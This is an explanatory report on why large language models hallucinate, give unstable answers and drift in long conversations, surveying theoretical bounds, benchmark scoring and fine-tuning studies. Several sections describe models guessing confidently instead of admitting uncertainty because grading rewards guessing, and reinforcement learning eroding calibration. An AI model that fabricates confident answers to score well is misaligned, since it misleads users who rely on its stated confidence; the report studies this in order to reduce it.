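# Causes of hallucination and instability in large language models: training versus inference

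## What are hallucination, instability and drift, and where could they come from?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do agents, which are systems that let a model take a series of actions, such as editing code. All of them fail in three ways that people often lump together. They state falsehoods (hallucination), they give different answers to the same question (output instability), and in long conversations they stray from what the user first asked for (context drift).

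Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. Some attribute them to training, which sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, inside the model. Others attribute them to what happens during inference, when someone runs the finished model with its weights fixed.

### Three different failures

A hallucination is a plausible false statement. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

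Output instability means that a model gives different answers to the same question, or to rewordings with the same meaning. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a model answers $3.7 billion when asked for a company's Q2 2024 profit, but $4.1 billion when asked how much profit the company reported for the second quarter of 2024. At least one figure must be false, but a reader can see the instability without knowing the true figure.

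Context drift is a gradual departure from earlier instructions, facts or goals. Suppose a lawyer starts a conversation by telling a chatbot to cite only Ontario statutes. The first ten answers comply, but the thirtieth cites a law from New York. The citation may be accurate, but it violates the lawyer's instruction. Legal Tech Monitor's *Prompting or Negotiating* (2026), a practitioner's commentary, describes reliability in legal work as partly a matter of "whether constraints hold over time".

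Hallucination and instability can occur together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Some researchers call this overlap "confabulation". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as arbitrary answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, and that may conflict between samples.

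A model can also give the same false answer consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each, with some randomness switched on. If all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, they counted the error as self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Newer systems also repeat their errors. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), agents built on GPT-5 repeatedly converged on a wrong fix in 19 of 50 coding tasks, and agents built on Llama 4 did so in 33.

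A model can also be mostly right and still unstable. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time, then over five independent runs it will get only about 59% of the questions right every time (0.9⁵). Average accuracy doesn't show this instability. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, one model answered 46 of 96 questions correctly in each of two rounds, but ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of 24 agent tasks that succeeded at least once in repeated runs, only 12 succeeded every time.

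*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separately reports the mean accuracy over all runs, the share of cases that a model gets right on every run, and the share on which every run gives the same verdict, right or wrong. Counting only the cases that are right on every run would not distinguish a case that gets the same wrong verdict on all five runs from one that is wrong only once, but measuring agreement between runs does.

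Repeating a single question cannot reveal drift, because each repeat starts a new conversation. A model could answer the first question in a conversation accurately and consistently but drift by the fortieth.

### What counts as a hallucination?

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The term later spread to false statements about the world in general.

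Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This is a hallucination by the standard used for summarization, because it contradicts the supplied text, but it is correct by the standard of general knowledge. They want anyone who measures hallucination to specify what serves as the reference for truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

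Three senses matter for the argument about causes, because each one directs suspicion to a different place.

- **Any plausible falsehood.** This is the sense in the work of Kalai and colleagues. If a model invents a birthday, an obvious suspect is the training data, which may never have contained the date.
- **A contradiction of the supplied text**, often called an intrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine an article reporting that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, and a summary stating that it exceeded them. Here a gap in the training data explains nothing, because the fact was on the page. The question is why the model failed to use it.
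- **A confident error.** Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, exclude errors that carry an appropriate hedge. "Possibly 1987, but I'm not sure" would not be a hallucination even if the year were wrong. What needs explaining is then the missing hedge as much as the missing fact, and suspicion moves to whatever makes a model sound certain.

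The choice of definition affects how many hallucinations are counted. If a developer teaches a model to add "I'm not sure" to half of its wrong answers, the count falls by half when hallucination means a confident error, but stays the same when it means a plausible falsehood. Unless it names a narrower sense, this report uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, the definition that assumes least about causes.

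### From data to answer

**Pretraining.** Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model receives them in place of letters. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a model might receive the word DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, gets such questions right by spelling the word letter by letter. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

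**Post-training.** Developers then train the base model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Developers can also teach the model at this stage to abstain, meaning to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. After this the weights stay fixed, and everything below belongs to inference.

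The **context** is all the text the model receives for a given answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents found by a search. When the weights are fixed, the model has no other record of the conversation. If software removes an early instruction to save space, the model no longer has access to it.

The model uses the context and its weights to compute a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold".

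Calibration is how closely probabilities like these match the actual share of correct answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate true answers from false ones. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are wrong.

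**Decoding.** A decoding rule turns the probabilities into one chosen token. Its main setting is the temperature, *T*, which the survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, writes as

p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "raise" increases from 60% to about 78%, and at 2 it falls to about 47%. At zero, the model always outputs the most likely token. If the true continuation is "cut", the model is right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it makes them more accurate only when the most likely token is correct.

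The serving hardware can make answers vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the chips are handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

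**Control structure.** Most products surround the model with software that frames the task, selects the context, checks the output or decides when to search and when to stop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, calls this software the harness and describes it as where developers can make constraints, monitoring and feedback explicit. One such tool is constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model may produce at each step. It could force a model to produce only valid chess moves, as O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* notes, but those moves could still be bad.

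### Two positions, and the ground between them

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to training, and its persistence to the tests that guide training. They argue that pretraining produces falsehoods even when the data contain no errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn (they prove a lower limit on the error rate). Post-training removes some of these falsehoods. But developers compare models on benchmarks that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. O4-mini ranks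 higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable, since a model can abstain, and they want mainstream tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer explicitly.

Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026), in *CogniConsole*, emphasize the role of inference-time control, the layer of computation that frames the task and selects the context, and object to treating reliability as mainly a matter of model capability. In their view, many failures occur because this layer does not specify firmly enough what the model should attend to or which rules must persist. They support this with an experiment in which adding structure around an unchanged model reduced both variation and failures. This implies that developers should design and test control as a separate component instead of relying on larger models alone.

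The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, since each could be right about the failures it addresses. Kalai and colleagues set out to explain false statements. The examples in Figueiredo and Franceschi's abstract are context drift and inconsistent adherence to constraints, not invented facts.

Lamba and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, sorted the proposed causes of hallucination by stage, and paired each root cause with a condition that triggers it.

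| Stage | Root cause | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Biased text | Ambiguous or culturally sensitive prompts | Skewed answers |
| Data | Sparse or poor-quality text | Lack of evidence or sources | Invented facts and citations |
| Data | Conflicting text | Uncertain context | Self-contradiction |
| Training | Memorized passages | Specialized or memorized prompts | Verbatim recall or confident false continuations |
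| Training | Poor fine-tuning | Narrow or biased examples | Overconfident errors |
| Training | Design that favors fluency | Long answers without sources | Fluent falsehoods |
| Inference | Conflicting input | Vague or contradictory prompts | Inconsistent answers |
| Inference | Poor use of context | Long context | Irrelevant or invented replies |
| Inference | Questions beyond the training data | Unfamiliar subjects | Confident invention |
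| Inference | Decoding errors | Rules that favor the likeliest tokens | Early errors that grow |

They conclude that hallucinations rarely have a single cause. In their example, a model writing a biography gives a lawyer's occupation as "doctor" because that token has the highest probability. Training produced that probability, decoding selected the token, and each later sentence builds on the mistake. The table lists proposed causes but does not measure how much each one contributes.

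Researchers also classify the causes differently. Lamba and colleagues count questions beyond the training data as an inference problem, such as when a model gives a population for Atlantis. Kalai and colleagues treat a birthday missing from the data as a training problem, although the situation is much the same, since in both cases the answer isn't in the model's weights. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) divides causes into the prompt and the model, and counts sampling strategies as part of the model, whereas Lamba and colleagues count them as inference. Two surveys that blame the model can therefore mean quite different things.

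Some behavior depends on both training and inference, however one draws the line between them. Kalai and colleagues trace models' habit of guessing to the incentives behind training, but they also found that a few words in the prompt changed it. They added a scoring rule to SimpleQA questions and gave them to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models abstained more often when the rule offered more credit for abstaining.

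## Why would pretraining alone produce false statements?

Models produce some falsehoods because they learn to repeat mistakes in their pretraining text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would hallucinate even if that text contained no errors. They prove a minimum rate of falsehoods for any model whose probabilities match the error-free text in one specific way.

A language model can avoid false statements entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only copying sentences from its error-free training data. A model that exactly matched the true distribution of text would not err either, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues therefore have to show why pretraining produces models that do err.

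### From writing statements to judging them

Their argument links producing valid statements to recognizing them. They split a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p, which gives no probability to errors. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

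They then define a task called "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier must label each test item as valid or as an error. Half of the items are valid strings, with the same relative frequencies as in the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to appear.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. That threshold is the probability each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

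error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the strings above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from looking separately at the two mistakes a classifier can make. When it labels a false string valid, that string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice its share of the test to the model's error rate.

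Suppose the classifier labels some valid strings as errors, and these strings make up a share q of the training text. They add q/2 to the misclassification rate, because only half of the test comes from that text. The model must also assign strings below the threshold a total probability within δ of q. Very little of that probability can go to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

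In a small example, the birthdays of 100 people come up equally often in the world's text, and a training set happens to include only 50 of them. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 36,400 possible errors. "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer but never occurs in this text.

| What the model writes | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
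|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 known birthdays half the time, and random dates for the other people half the time | 25% | 0 | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| The 50 known birthdays half the time, and "I don't know" half the time | 25% | 50% | None | 0 |
| Only the 50 known birthdays | 25% | 50% | None | 0 |
| Only "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | None | 0 |
| All 100 correct birthdays, equally often | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

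The guessing model comes very close to its minimum. The three models that abstain or repeat themselves avoid errors only by having a large δ, since they produce some strings far more often than those strings appear in the training text. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run a similar check on three models that never hallucinate and find no conflict with the theorem.

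### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is high when the model gives that text a low probability.

To see how this affects δ, take the set A of all strings above the threshold, multiply their probabilities by 1 + α, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Horokh and Rizzo show that the loss becomes

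old loss + log(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and δ is the absolute value of that difference. If δ is not zero, a slight adjustment in one direction will reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that any model flexible enough to make such adjustments should end pretraining with a small δ. In the birthday example, pretraining would lower the abstaining model's probability of saying "I don't know", because the training text never contains that answer.

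A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It depends only on totals at a single threshold, so even a model that knows nothing and gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. A chatbot that abstained whenever it was unsure and reported its confidence perfectly could still have a large δ, because people seldom admit ignorance that often in ordinary text.

The direct evidence is limited. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of freely generated text, which is what the theory concerns.

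### Facts that appear only once

The theorem turns a question about falsehoods into one about which statements are hard to judge. Birthdays are hard to judge because, unlike spelling, they don't follow patterns that a model can learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example of an arbitrary fact, the year *The Shining* was published. No rule implies that it was 1977, so a model can only learn the date from text that mentions it.

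For facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with a countable quantity. If a birthday never appears in the training data, nothing the model learns can depend on it, so the date could just as well be picked at random after training. On such birthdays the classifier does no better than a coin flip on average, so the misclassification rate depends on how many birthdays the training data left out.

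Nobody can directly observe the probability that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

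Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. They prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" selects the question with the fewest wrong answers. The paper's main example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

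The correction terms weaken this bound slightly. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with 100,000 it disappears. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much higher. They describe a simple calibrated algorithm that memorizes every answer it sees, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses. With a billion examples, its error rate would almost certainly be no more than 20%.

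That algorithm also shows where the errors fall. It gets every fact that it saw once right, and makes its mistakes on facts that it never saw. The singletons only indicate how many of those there are. (Real models may also fail to recall facts that they did see.)

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a training set contains Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, not 2 out of 3. The predicted error rate also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Users would see more errors if they mostly asked about obscure people, and fewer if they asked about celebrities.

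Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result without prompts or abstentions. Their bound, which also holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents. For example, a single post might say that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of the facts in such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent the facts in about half of the similar posts it writes.

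### What the bound leaves unexplained

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to err on facts that appear many times, or on facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120523. This fits with how rarely models get a country's capital wrong. It doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing articles and books, since real ones are usually mentioned in several places, including the author's website and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

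Kalai and colleagues treat this as a case of a poor model, which their main theorem also covers. If no model of a certain type can tell valid strings from errors, every model of that type must produce errors. Their example is the trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot reliably choose between "her" and "his" in "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", because the previous two words are "out of" in both sentences. It must be wrong at least half the time. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a similar failure, because the model reads tokens rather than individual letters.

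A fabricated citation and a fabricated birthday both come from training, but they may have different causes. More training text might supply the missing birthday, but it would not necessarily help a model that has already seen the correct citation.

The theory also explains little about why models contradict a document supplied to them. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that these contradictions must occur, because software can compare an answer with the source and filter out the mistakes. None of this addresses context drift.

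Miao and Kearns tested the earlier bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They tried to work out how much each term contributes, but the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they studied only the general relationship between hallucination, monofacts and miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues regard the results as largely supporting theirs. The bound is more useful for identifying which facts are risky than for predicting how often a particular model will hallucinate.

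### Does decoding matter?

The theorem holds for any distribution over text, so it does not depend on the model's architecture or on predicting one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala explain that training a model to predict tokens is statistically the same as training it to predict whole documents, because the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They allow that generating text token by token could cause further errors in models with limited computation.

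The theorem's error rate, however, applies to text sampled from the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature doesn't help with a birthday that was not in the training data, since whichever date the model outputs has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Abstentions in the training text could help. Suppose 10% of the training examples about obscure birthdays read "I don't know". A calibrated model that has not seen someone's birthday would give 10% of its probability to "I don't know" and about 0.25% to each of the 365 dates. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce a date nine times out of ten, and that date would almost always be wrong. But always choosing the most likely answer would produce "I don't know". This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the decoding rule has changed the distribution of outputs and given it a large δ.

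So even under these ideal assumptions, decoding affects how many of the falsehoods learned in pretraining reach the user. How much it helps in practice depends on how often people write that they don't know something. Kalai and Vempala note that training text seldom contains such retractions.

### From base models to assistants

Everything so far concerns base models. Post-training can raise δ by teaching a model to abstain far more often than ordinary text does, and the theorem then sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept that an assistant that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense. They point out that anyone could use a database of answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

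The proof explains why the tendency to make false statements exists before post-training begins, but not why finished assistants still invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to grading that rewards guessing.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could also avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration in some other way. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements not in its training data. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, they prove that a model must innovate to hallucinate, and that one that innovates will very probably hallucinate. Poor calibration therefore helps prevent hallucination only if it stops the model from producing new statements.

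Das and Srivastava's bounds also show that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination while the model still innovates. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds had left that possibility open because it weakens as the training set grows, but Das and Srivastava's bounds do not.

These results depend heavily on an assumption, shared with the earlier work, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, almost any new statement is false, because false statements far outnumber true ones. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also counts a statement as true only if it could appear in the source of the training data. If that source is Wikipedia, a correct sentence that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

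### The trade-off between validity and breadth

Another line of research studies a learner that is given an endless stream of valid strings from an unknown language, but no invalid ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that such a learner can reach a point after which every string it produces is new and valid, even when it cannot identify the language.

Their algorithm at first covers the language broadly but makes mistakes. As it sees more examples, it avoids mistakes by producing less varied output, a failure that researchers call mode collapse. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas examine this drawback in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024).

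Suppose the strings are numbers and the learner has seen 4, 8 and 12. The language might be the multiples of four or all even numbers. If the learner produces only multiples of four, it will be right either way, but it may leave out half of the language. If it also produces 6, it will be wrong if the language is the multiples of four.

Kalavasis and colleagues distinguish consistency (producing nothing invalid) from breadth (being able to produce every valid string the learner has not yet seen). For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data cannot have both. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) proves strong impossibility results for a stricter requirement, timely breadth, but concludes that hallucination can be "minimized yet not completely eliminated".

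These proofs establish a trade-off, but they don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong. A model that could produce every true birthday, including those it had never seen, would have to risk producing false ones. But a chatbot doesn't need that much breadth, and one way to give it up is to abstain, as in the birthday argument.

### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) goes further and concludes that every language model a computer could run will give some false answers. The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. In its simplest form, the argument lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other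 than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. The paper extends the argument to show that each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The result does not depend on architecture, training data or prompts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and states its premise that the correct answers can come from a function outside the list of models. The proof constructs that function to contradict the models. This shows that no model can be right under every conceivable definition of truth, but it gives no reason to expect errors about court cases or company profits.

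The theorem also gives no error rate, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) points out. The paper proves an even stronger theorem, that for a single set of correct answers, every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. But those inputs can be extremely rare. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a thousand pages long, and a model could get all of them wrong without any user noticing.

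Diagonalization works only if the model's answer counts as wrong, so the argument doesn't apply to a model that abstains if "I don't know" is always acceptable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) avoids this exception by treating a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is "inevitable" is therefore about whether declining to answer counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues think it shouldn't, which seems right when someone asks about a stranger's birthday.

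### Is the transformer to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token through its relations to other tokens. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that this imitates how people find meaning in the world, but without the grounding in time, mood and practical concern that people have. They conclude that a transformer must produce coherent text whether or not it is true.

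Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt stating that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo, who lived many centuries later, and asking how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may invent an influence because the two names often occur near the same topics. They acknowledge that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, and that a model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked directly. They attribute the improvement to later training and added software, which they say hide the problem without removing it.

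This is a philosophical argument with illustrations, not a proof. The Aristotle example shows that a model can have the relevant facts and fail to use them, which the singleton bound does not explain, but it doesn't show that transformers are the cause. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a completely different architecture would also produce false birthdays if pretraining fitted it equally well to the same text. Better evidence would come from training another architecture on the same data and finding that it made fewer errors of this kind.

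A transformer has to output a token at each step, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov write that a transformer has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain", yet gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

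## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add hallucinations or remove them?

Post-training can add hallucinations or remove them. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The effect on hallucination depends on what the examples contain and what the grader rewards.

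### The incentive to guess

The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold *t* should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75, that is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives this penalty as 2, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 puts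 the threshold at two-thirds.) Giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for errors creates the same incentive without negative marks.

Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, and candidates were told so. Tests of language models rarely work this way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

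Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still pays whenever the search fails to find an answer.

This review shows what the tests reward, but not how much they affect the models. The proposed mechanism is that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple way to reduce hallucination. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. With GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

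Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. At every penalty, a version of the two-answer method now improved the scores of all four models they tested. It helped even with no penalty, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Developers' documents already treat abstaining as better than a wrong answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks abstaining below a correct answer but above a wrong one, without specifying the size of the gaps. They also cite the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under that scoring, a model improves its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% confident.

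### What happened to GPT-4's calibration

GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so. A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose that, among questions a model cannot tell apart, the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. But if training rewards only right answers, a model that chooses A with probability *q* earns an average of

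0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when *q* is 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to choose A every time, and its probabilities no longer reveal the 40% chance of error. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 for answers that people preferred, so its actual training was more complicated than this.

Worse calibration does not necessarily mean more hallucination, since learning to abstain can also worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every answer wrong can even look perfectly calibrated if it reports 0% confidence each time. The GPT-4 result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether it is right, but not that GPT-4 invented more facts afterwards.

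### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning can cause errors without any scoring. The example answers it uses often contain facts that the base model never learned, and several researchers suspected that training a model to state such facts teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

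They first found out which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples. With each set, the model gave one answer at temperature zero and 16 at temperature 0.5. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts.

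The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, they had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts had done little harm. After 50 passes they had learned all the facts, and the harm was large. In a copy that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%, and accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

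Across all the mixtures, a simple equation described test accuracy fairly well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning known examples improved accuracy by about as much as learning unknown ones reduced it. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of organizations. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers without knowledge to support them.

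Later work confirmed that fine-tuning on new facts increases hallucinations but questioned the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning as hallucinations. In their main model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy ended at about 96%.

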